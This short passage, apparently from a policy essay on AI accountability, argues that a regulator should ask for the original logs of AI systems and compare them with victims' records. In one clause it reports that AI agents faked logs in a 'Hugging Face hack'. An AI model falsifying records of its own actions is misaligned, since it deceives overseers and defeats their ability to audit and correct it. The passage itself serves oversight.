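These facts are harder for outsiders to check than facts about a layoff, because someone harmed by an AI system rarely knows which commands it ran. The developer's logs can also be wrong, like the ones the agents faked in the Hugging Face hack. An AI regulator should therefore ask for the original logs as well as the developer's account of them, and compare both with the records of whoever was attacked or injured.
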